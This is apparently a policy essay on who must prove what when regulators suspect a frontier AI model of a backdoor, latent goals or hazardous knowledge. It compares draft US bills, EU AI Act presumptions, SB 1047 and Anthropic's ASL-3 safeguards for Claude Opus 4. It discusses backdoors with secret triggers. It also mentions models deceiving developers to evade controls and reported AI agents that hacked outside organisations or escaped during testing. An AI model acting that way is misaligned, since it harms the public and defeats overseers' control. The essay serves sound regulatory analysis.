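Imminence is harder to show. The hacking group might use the phrase tomorrow, in five years or never, and there is no warning before somebody triggers a backdoor. The department could argue that the harm is imminent if the word means that it could happen at any moment. If "imminent" means that the harm is about to happen, the department would need evidence such as an intercepted message setting a date.

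The department also has to persuade the judge, which depends largely on what it must prove. Suppose both sides put the chance of a backdoor at 30% before the evaluator's search and agree that the search had a detection rate of 20%. The clean result lowers the chance to about 26%. If the department must show that a backdoor more likely than not exists, it clearly loses, although a one in four chance of a backdoor in the electricity grid would alarm almost anyone. But the draft's test is about a *risk*. If that means the department only has to prove a serious chance of a backdoor, 26% might be enough.

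In practice the two sides would not agree on 30%. The company's experts might say 2%, because most deleted files are innocent. There is no long record of similar cases to show which estimate is right, so the judge would have to choose between them without deferring to anyone who specializes in making such estimates.

If somebody found the phrase, the department could easily prove its case by typing it in front of the judge and showing the flaw appear. But by then the developer would probably have withdrawn the model. The power to block therefore matters most while the phrase is unknown, which is also when the department is most likely to lose.

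The draft works better for hazardous knowledge, because a tester who finds it can show the judge a transcript. The department might then have to argue only about whether the harm is imminent. A latent goal would be harder to prove in court, since the company could offer an innocent explanation for each piece of evidence.

### The critics and Anthropic's defence

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it in use. In the example, the judge would have to weigh the electricity companies' trouble without their software tool, but would have no such instruction about the blackout. The judge would already have considered the blackout to some extent when deciding whether the risk was large enough. But a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of a million deaths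 both pass that test, and a judge who then weighs the harm an order would do should take that difference into account.

Calvin also thought that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk, and Stanciuc reports that it would also bar other federal agencies and officials from doing so. If he is right, the draft would remove existing ways to stop a model and replace them with one that the government could seldom use.

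Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticized the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves without meeting any standard. He expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would make the department's burden of persuasion harder to meet, because it needs evidence from inside the company and an evaluator with a low detection rate will rarely supply any. Hashim adds that the department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could fix the problem.

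Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that stopping a model is a large power that officials could misuse, so courts should hold the government to a meaningful standard. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed. He based his approach on how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals.

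Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the workplace comparison counts against the draft. Under US workplace safety law, the government also has to go to court, but it can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and the two sides argue the case afterwards. He thinks the government needs to be able to act at least that fast on frontier models, because some mistakes with them would be permanent. He takes the danger of abuse seriously, but points out that officials already removed Fable 5 from the market without any proper procedure, and he would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

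Cimino's defence has another weakness. He says the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, officials could presumably still do to the next model what they did to Fable 5, and the high standard of review would protect companies only when officials chose to use the new procedure.

After the criticism, Cimino said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it. The figures for the size of the catastrophe required came from California law, and he said it was probably time to re-evaluate them. On the burden of proof, he offered only to continue the discussion.

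### Blocking first and arguing afterwards

The main rival bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also puts the burden on the government, but it would probably produce the opposite result in the backdoor case. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

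The bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate.

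The definition of "imminent" is also more helpful to the government. An imminent catastrophic risk is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a large enough disaster. So the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. An untriggered backdoor in the electricity grid would fit this fairly well. Lawyers might still argue about whether a model that obeys a stranger's secret phrase is "evading control" of its developer, one of the kinds of incident the bill covers.

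A developer that receives a provisional order has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from then to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and bears "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The bill's definitions don't include "adequate evidence". In the federal contracting rules for suspending a contractor suspected of wrongdoing, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well short of "more likely than not". If it means the same in this bill, the contractor's deleted files might well be enough.

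The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be presenting its case to someone its own head had picked. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. A court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and ordinarily cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows. A Secretary who suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse might therefore never have to defend the suspension in court, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional.

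The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office accurately states that the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order". But the developer would still usually lose when the evidence is inconclusive, because the standard of proof is low, the hearing takes place inside the department and the court looks only for serious errors. A reader of the summary could easily assume the opposite. Anthropic's draft places the burden on the same department, yet under it the developer would usually win such a case. The standard of proof and the choice of who decides matter at least as much here as which side bears the burden.

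The bill contains some protection against arbitrary officials. The Secretary must tell Congress about each order within three days, can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and must lift an order once the danger has passed. The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

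Two other proposals are less developed. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This phrase specifies how bad the danger must be, but not how convincing the evidence must be or who has to be convinced. Maloy said that companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before wide release, which sounds like a burden of production. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text. Stan reports that under the draft Senate negotiators were discussing, a company could challenge in federal court a decision to block its model. As the party bringing the case, the company would probably have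 to show that the government had acted unlawfully, unless the law provided otherwise.

None of these emergency powers requires approval before release, whereas the MONITOR Act would. Under these powers, a developer could sell a model until the government acted.

### Developers produce the evidence and the state persuades

A regulator can't prove that a model is dangerous if it never sees the test results. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 created this problem for chemicals by requiring officials to have evidence of risk before they could demand the tests that would provide it. The natural solution is to split the burden of proof, so that developers must produce the evidence and the government must still show that the model is dangerous.

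California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that apply the first half of this idea. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report a serious incident. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

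New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, Illinois passed SB 315 in response to the laws in the other two states. SB 315's distinctive feature is independent audits.

To fine a company under SB 53, California has to prove that the company failed to publish something, or promised a test and didn't run it. That's much easier than proving that a model contains a backdoor, because people leave records of what they did. But a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising fewer tests. California may address this. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the state's November 2026 recommendations call for baseline standards set by the state.

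In the electricity example, SB 53 might not even bring the problem to the state's attention. The incidents a developer must report include injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, model theft that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A suspected backdoor that nobody has triggered is none of these. An employee might still report it to the state, since the law protects staff working on risk who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety.

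The FRONTIER Act would catch more, because it counts unauthorized changes to a model as a reportable incident even when no harm follows. Somebody could argue that the contractor's files caused such a change. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but that the government could still act only on very large risks. The government would therefore learn about many models that it had no power to stop. Both this bill and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, replacing the state laws' duties to produce evidence with federal ones.

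*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for the split version. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It leaves companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical expertise, and then lets the government check what they say. Anthropic supported SB 53 with a related argument, that without required disclosure, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

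Trusting and verifying works well when verification gives a clear answer. If a company reports that it ran 3,000 tests and the logs contain only 300, the state knows what to do. But the state might verify that the company ran all 3,000 and reported them honestly, and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a first step that later laws should strengthen, and those laws will have to settle what happens in that case.

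### How much evidence to wait for

Scholars have had the same argument about AI policy in general. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argued that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They recommended encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, improving the monitoring of harm after release, and legally protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani and Singer had also been the lead writers of the California report that first set out "trust but verify".

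The argument for this approach is strongest where regulators know little, because rules written for an imagined danger may miss the real one. For example, a government might require every company to filter virus recipes out of training data, then learn that models can work out the recipes from ordinary biology textbooks. The rule would have burdened every company without protecting anyone.

Earlier that year Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had criticized such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is irreplaceable, but objected to holding regulation to a standard of evidence so high that governments neglect whole classes of risk. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The available evidence is also skewed, because AI companies choose much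 of what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. They argued that governments that want evidence-based policy should first aim for rules that help people find and study the risks.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both call for developers to produce much more evidence, and neither supports governments simply waiting for it. They differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and co-authors worry more about policy that gets ahead of the science, while Casper and colleagues worry more about demands for science that delay policy.

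For properties that tests can miss, the second worry depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose again that 50 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous property, and that the government can block a model only after somebody demonstrates the property. If tests have a detection rate of 80%, the government can stop 40 of the 50. If the rate is 20%, it can stop 10, and the other 40 pass the tests and stay on the market. More research into testing would help in both cases, which is the hope behind evidence-seeking policy. But a backdoor with a random trigger may keep the detection rate close to zero for a long time, so the government might not see the property demonstrated until an attack.

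## The view that thresholds should create presumptions developers can rebut

A *rebuttable presumption* is a compromise between requiring the government to demonstrate a backdoor before it can act and requiring the developer to rule out every possible backdoor. Under the first rule, the government may have to wait for the attack, and under the second, the developer may never be able to sell anything. With a rebuttable presumption, the government proves a fact it can prove, such as how much computing went into training a model, and the law draws a conclusion from it, such as that the model is dangerous. The conclusion stands unless the developer brings enough evidence against it.

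American courts have long presumed that a letter arrived if the sender shows that she addressed, stamped and posted it properly. Posting is the triggering fact and arrival is the presumed fact. The addressee can rebut the presumption with evidence that the letter never came. The rule makes sense because most letters arrive and the sender can't check the addressee's home for the letter.

Similar reasons apply to AI. A model trained with an enormous amount of computing is more likely to have dangerous abilities than a small one, and its developer holds most of the evidence. Computing is also a convenient trigger because training records can show that a run stayed below a limit as easily as they can show that it went over. But nobody can show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge or a backdoor, which is what the developer would have to do to rebut the presumption.

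### Thayer and Morgan

In *A Preliminary Treatise on Evidence at the Common Law* (1898), the Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer argued that a presumption only forces the other side to produce evidence. Once the addressee swears that no letter came, the presumption that a mailed letter arrived disappears, and the court decides the case as if that presumption had never existed. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the sender loses, because she had the burden of persuasion all along. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory.

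Edmund Morgan, who taught at Harvard a generation later, thought this made presumptions too easy to defeat, because lawmakers create them for good reasons and one doubtful witness shouldn't be able to cancel them. In his version, the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the addressee has to convince the court that the letter never arrived and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

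Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence follows Thayer in most federal civil cases, unless a statute provides otherwise. California's Evidence Code includes both kinds of presumption. One that only helps a court decide the case shifts the burden of production, while one that serves a wider public policy shifts the burden of persuasion. Under California's test, a presumption meant to prevent pandemics would probably shift the burden of persuasion, as Morgan proposed.

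The choice seldom matters much for letters, because a court can usually decide whether it believes the addressee, but it matters a great deal for a property that nobody can rule out. Suppose the law presumes that every model above a certain size contains hazardous knowledge, and the company from the opening example submits its 3,000 clean test answers. A reasonable person could accept them as evidence that the knowledge is absent, so in Thayer's version the presumption vanishes. The regulator then has to prove that the model is dangerous, and because it can't, the model goes on sale. In Morgan's version the company still has to convince the regulator. If the regulator doubts that the company's testers would have found the knowledge, the model stays off the market.

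Thayer's version therefore gives much the same result as making the government show danger, except that the developer has to run some tests first. Morgan's resembles making the developer show safety, but only for models above the threshold.

Morgan's version also needs a strict standard of proof. If the standard were "more likely than not" and only 5% of models above the threshold had the property, a developer could rebut the presumption without running any tests.

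### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

The best-known presumption of this kind is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act. The article classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but doesn't need permission to sell it.

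The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. So it presumes that a large model is among the most advanced, not directly that the model could help somebody make a virus. A provider can rebut this presumption by showing that its model scores lower than the leading ones on the same tests, whereas it couldn't prove that no prompt would elicit dangerous instructions.

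It isn't obvious whether the EU's presumption is Thayer's kind or Morgan's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the provider "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption, which on its own would be a burden of production. But the Commission then asks whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Under the law itself, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission rejects poorly substantiated arguments if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. A provider whose evidence is inconclusive will therefore probably stay in the class, as Morgan would have wanted. It might not have to prove as much as he would require, since evidence can throw obvious doubt on a conclusion without disproving it. The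 guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

Companies have rebutted a presumption with very similar wording. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that the largest online platforms are "gatekeepers" with special duties. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser did not qualify, although they had enough users to trigger the presumption. It rejected the arguments of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2024.

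### A model just over the line

Suppose a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training sets, and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens of text. Engineers commonly estimate six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25.

The model will be 20% over the threshold. The company knows this before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out. The notification gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The company can include its arguments against the presumption, but the model may not exist yet, in which case the evidence would be a forecast based on how well smaller models of the same design score and how quickly scores rise with size.

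Poor scores are probably the best evidence a company could offer. If it can show that its model will fall well short of the leading models in mathematics, programming, biology and long independent tasks, the presumption looks wrong. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations, so being only 20% over should help. The guidelines strongly advise providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools, because these affect what it can do.

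A low score doesn't always show a lack of ability, since a model may refuse questions it could answer. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) reports that OpenAI addressed this by counting refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, and describes this as a choice between overestimating the model's ability and missing it. A low score under this method would give a provider a more convincing case that its model lacks the ability. The Commission could also ask for a version trained not to refuse.

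The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, even if the company trains the model to refuse questions about viruses and monitors every customer. In the Commission's view, the risk remains and the provider still has to manage it. The Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to argue that a model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons" even though it matches the leading models, but neither document gives an example of an argument that would succeed.

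The 3,000 clean answers would also be of surprisingly little use, because a model can give no dangerous help in a test and still be as capable as any in the world. A model can also be dangerous after it leaves the class. The Commission compares it with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that would have matched them two years ago might now be well behind, but any information it could give about viruses would help a novice as much as before.

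Filing arguments doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition, and if it accepts them, the duties end only on the day the provider is told. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example because it plans to train the model much further. The Commission can still return the model to the class on other criteria, including its reach. On reach, the Act also presumes that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, a provision that *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) quotes.

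### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The company might instead compare its model with a weaker one that has already passed a full assessment. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, uses this idea for models that are already in the class. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories don't have to bring in outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on the relevant tests and have no known differences from it that would raise the risk.

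Comparing a new model with an earlier one avoids the problem of proving absence. Suppose careful testing has left a 1% chance that the earlier model could talk a novice through making a virus. If the new model is no better at any of the skills involved, its chance should be no more than about 1%, even if nobody repeats all the testing. The provider only has to show that the new model is no better at those skills, which tests can do fairly well.

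The ranking has to be based on the relevant skills. A model trained mostly on virology papers could score lower than the earlier model on every general exam but higher on virology, the subject that matters. The comparison also repeats any mistake in the original assessment. If the testers missed the earlier model's knowledge of viruses, a new model with slightly less of that knowledge would be wrongly cleared too.

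Comparing a model with stronger or weaker ones doesn't show whether it has a backdoor, because that depends on whether somebody tampered with its training. A weak model can contain a backdoor that a much stronger one lacks. Much the same is true of latent goals, although a weaker model would be less able to pursue them. The Commission would learn almost nothing about backdoors or latent goals from even a perfect rebuttal under Article 52.

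### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24 its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers that the Office expects them to have already checked whether their models count as having systemic risk.

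No decision on a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption seems to have become public by early December. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose provider succeeded would simply not be on it. The leading developers have little reason to try, since their best models plainly match the most advanced ones. They can also make the obligations that come with the classification easier to meet by signing the Code of Practice, which Martino Lena describes as creating a presumption of compliance. This presumption favors the developer, and she notes that the Code lets providers decide much of what counts as relevant evidence.

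The first big dispute is over when the EU's AI Act begins to apply to a model, not over the presumption itself. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research or development before putting them on the market. A presumption that a model is powerful has little effect if the resulting duties don't apply yet.

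### California's abandoned exemption

California considered a much more demanding kind of rebuttal. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that would probably perform as well. A developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", which a later draft renamed a "limited duty exemption". This required that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one.

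The bill defined hazardous capabilities by the harm they could enable, such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further. So before training began, the developer was supposed to rule out hazardous capabilities both in its own model and in versions that others might train further.

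A developer could claim the exemption more easily by comparing its model with one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had an exemption. The bill allowed this if the developer's model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. Since exempt models could be used to justify further exemptions, one mistaken exemption could lead to others.

The EU's procedure requires the provider to persuade the Commission, whereas SB 1047 let the developer reach its own conclusion and certify it to the state under penalty of perjury, without an official's prior agreement. Critics argued that no honest developer could sign such a statement about a model it hadn't built. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download and modify had particular reason to worry.

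By the summer of 2024, amendments had removed the exemption. Wiener had also narrowed the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. This spared small developers, who had the most use for an exemption, and probably made the exemption easier to drop. The final version required developers of covered models to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks of catastrophe. A developer can prove that it took care even though it cannot prove that a capability is absent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, does not require proof of absence either.

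### Computing as a trigger in 2026

Later evidence supports Newsom's objection. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN adds that the figures include the later stages of training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" still allows the strongest models to have used more.

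A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore misses some of the models it was meant to catch. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to get the same ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years.

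Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this is about a hundred times below the leading models and could burden smaller developers. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A company that can spend that much on one training run has substantial funding, but it may not have a team of lawyers.

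Sacks's objection is stronger against a fixed rule than against a presumption. If the threshold is too low, a developer with a weak model can rebut the presumption and avoid the requirements. If it is too high, the procedure misses some models, and the government has to find them one by one. This is a good argument for a low threshold, provided that rebuttal is easy. A developer might only have to run some standard tests and fill in a form, or might have to correspond with officials for months, in which case Sacks would have a point.

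Another option is to base the threshold on something closer to what the law is concerned with than computing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested in November that companies pace themselves partly by *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan's figures show why this could mislead. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that produces such gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

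Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring. Such tests measure danger more directly, but they can miss an ability, and then the model wouldn't trigger the presumption. The amount of computing used in training is a cruder trigger, but a developer can't miss 10^26 operations by choosing the wrong test. The EU's combination therefore seems sensible, since a count of operations puts a model in the class automatically and the Commission can add others based on tests.

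### Presumed defects in liability law

A presumption can also apply after someone has been harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone who sues normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But under the directive, courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

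Suppose an AI system that manages a family's home battery charges it too fast, and the house burns down. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the system's logs and test results, the court presumes that the system was defective. The family doesn't have to show what the missing records would have contained.

Now suppose the manufacturer hands over all its records, but they don't show whether the system was defective. The system passed thousands of tests, and no expert can explain which of its billions of numbers led to the fatal command. The directive has a presumption for this case too. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect is likely. This helps most in countries such as Germany, where courts ordinarily require near certainty even in civil cases. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but the passed tests may not be enough,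 since the fire suggests that they missed something.

The manufacturer's task is still easier than proving in advance that no input could ever make the model cause a fire. After an accident, it only has to account for one fire on one night, and evidence can often settle what happened. It can replay the night's data through the system or show that a faulty cable was to blame. For an engineered pandemic, though, a presumption that applies only afterwards would come far too late.

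### Presumptions based on the supplier's country

A government may care less about the evidence on a product than about who made it. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied telephone networks around the world, and US officials feared that the Chinese government could make it plant or exploit backdoors. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorizing new Huawei equipment for sale in the United States. Nobody had to find a backdoor in a particular router. The supplier's identity created a presumption that, for practical purposes, no evidence about the equipment could rebut.

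Britain first looked for evidence. From 2010, security specialists at a centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's products and source code. Huawei paid for the work and British intelligence supervised it. The specialists found many serious flaws, which officials attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese interference. They also had trouble confirming that the equipment ran the code they had read. After years of inspections, the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. In 2020, after US sanctions disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, the government ordered telephone companies to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

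A similar idea has come up for AI. In July 2026, Masnick of the technology site Techdirt described moves towards a US ban on Chinese models and wrote that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Much of the AI industry opposed such limits in an open letter that the chip maker Nvidia organized.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A telephone network needs regular updates from its supplier, who could add malicious code years after an inspection. A company that downloads a model can run it on its own computers without contacting the developer again, although any trigger planted during training would remain in the downloaded copy. But inspectors could at least read Huawei's source code, and nobody can yet read a model's parameters in the same way.

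Origin is also a rough guide to whether a model has a backdoor. A disgruntled contractor could tamper with an American model, and most Chinese models may have no backdoor. Masnick dismissed the campaign against Chinese models as a repeat of the one against TikTok, mixing claims about national security with propaganda about China. He may be right to suspect the motives, but even a small chance of a backdoor could be enough reason for a government to keep Chinese models out of a power station if the damage would be large and an equally good model were available elsewhere.

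A law based on origin would also have to specify when a model stops being Chinese, since an American company could download a Chinese model and train it further on its own data. The EU faced a similar question in its own rules, and generally treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should keep the paperwork, but exceeding it doesn't show that the extra training removed a backdoor.

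If Congress wanted the presumption to be rebuttable, it would have to specify what a company using a Chinese model could show to rebut it. Tests that found no backdoor would prove little about whether the model had one with a secret trigger. The company could more easily show that the model has no internet access, that it can't operate any equipment, and that a person checks all its code. But this evidence concerns the precautions around the model, and it would be just as relevant if the model did have a backdoor.

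## The view that the property should be assumed present and safeguards required

Since keeping a model offline and checking its code help whether or not it contains a backdoor, a regulator could assume that the backdoor exists and ask only whether the precautions are good enough. The argument for making this a general rule has five steps:

1. Nobody can show at a reasonable cost that a highly capable model lacks a dangerous property.
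2. Safeguards can limit the harm if the model does have the property.
3. Testers can measure how well the safeguards work.
4. The safeguards are cheap enough to be worth having even on models that turn out to be harmless.
5. So the law should stop asking whether the property is there, and require developers to protect people as if it were.

Suppose p is the probability that a model has the property, h is the chance that somebody uses it to cause a disaster if nothing stops them, and e is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the safeguards stop. The risk is then roughly

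p × h × (1 − e).

Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts cut the risk to a tenth, however likely the model is to have the property. A company that puts that probability at 2% and a regulator that puts it at 50% can therefore agree on the proportion by which the safeguards reduce the risk.

Assuming that the property is present means setting p to 1, which requires more effective safeguards. Suppose h is again 1 in 1,000, an invented figure, and the limit on risk is 1 in 100,000. The safeguards would then have to stop 99% of attempts. If the regulator accepted that p was only 5%, they would have to stop 80%.

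Under this rule, unlike a rebuttable presumption, a developer cannot escape the extra duties by presenting evidence that its model lacks the property. The company with 3,000 clean test answers would need the same safeguards as a company with none. The two sides can still argue about the safeguards, so the law also has to assign the burden of proof for those. If it lists particular safeguards, the developer only has to show that it installed them, which is easy, but the public suffers if the list is wrong. If it requires safeguards that work, the developer has to show that they do.

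The law would also need to specify which models the assumption covers, because a simple spelling checker, for example, should not require safeguards against pandemics. AI companies have mostly applied the assumption once they can no longer rule out a capability.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from certain danger thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

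Anthropic got mixed results when it tested Claude Opus 4 against this threshold. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that 5 or more would create significant extra risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out. That seems right for such small groups, because the ratio would have been almost 2.9 if the internet-only group had averaged 22%.

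Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the capability and one above 80% as showing it. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have worried the company. Outside specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

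Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. Kaplan said the company was not certain that the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. More testing of the same kind might not have settled the question, because Anthropic didn't know how far success in a written exercise would carry over to laboratory work. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked whether the companies' tests measure bioweapons risk at all.

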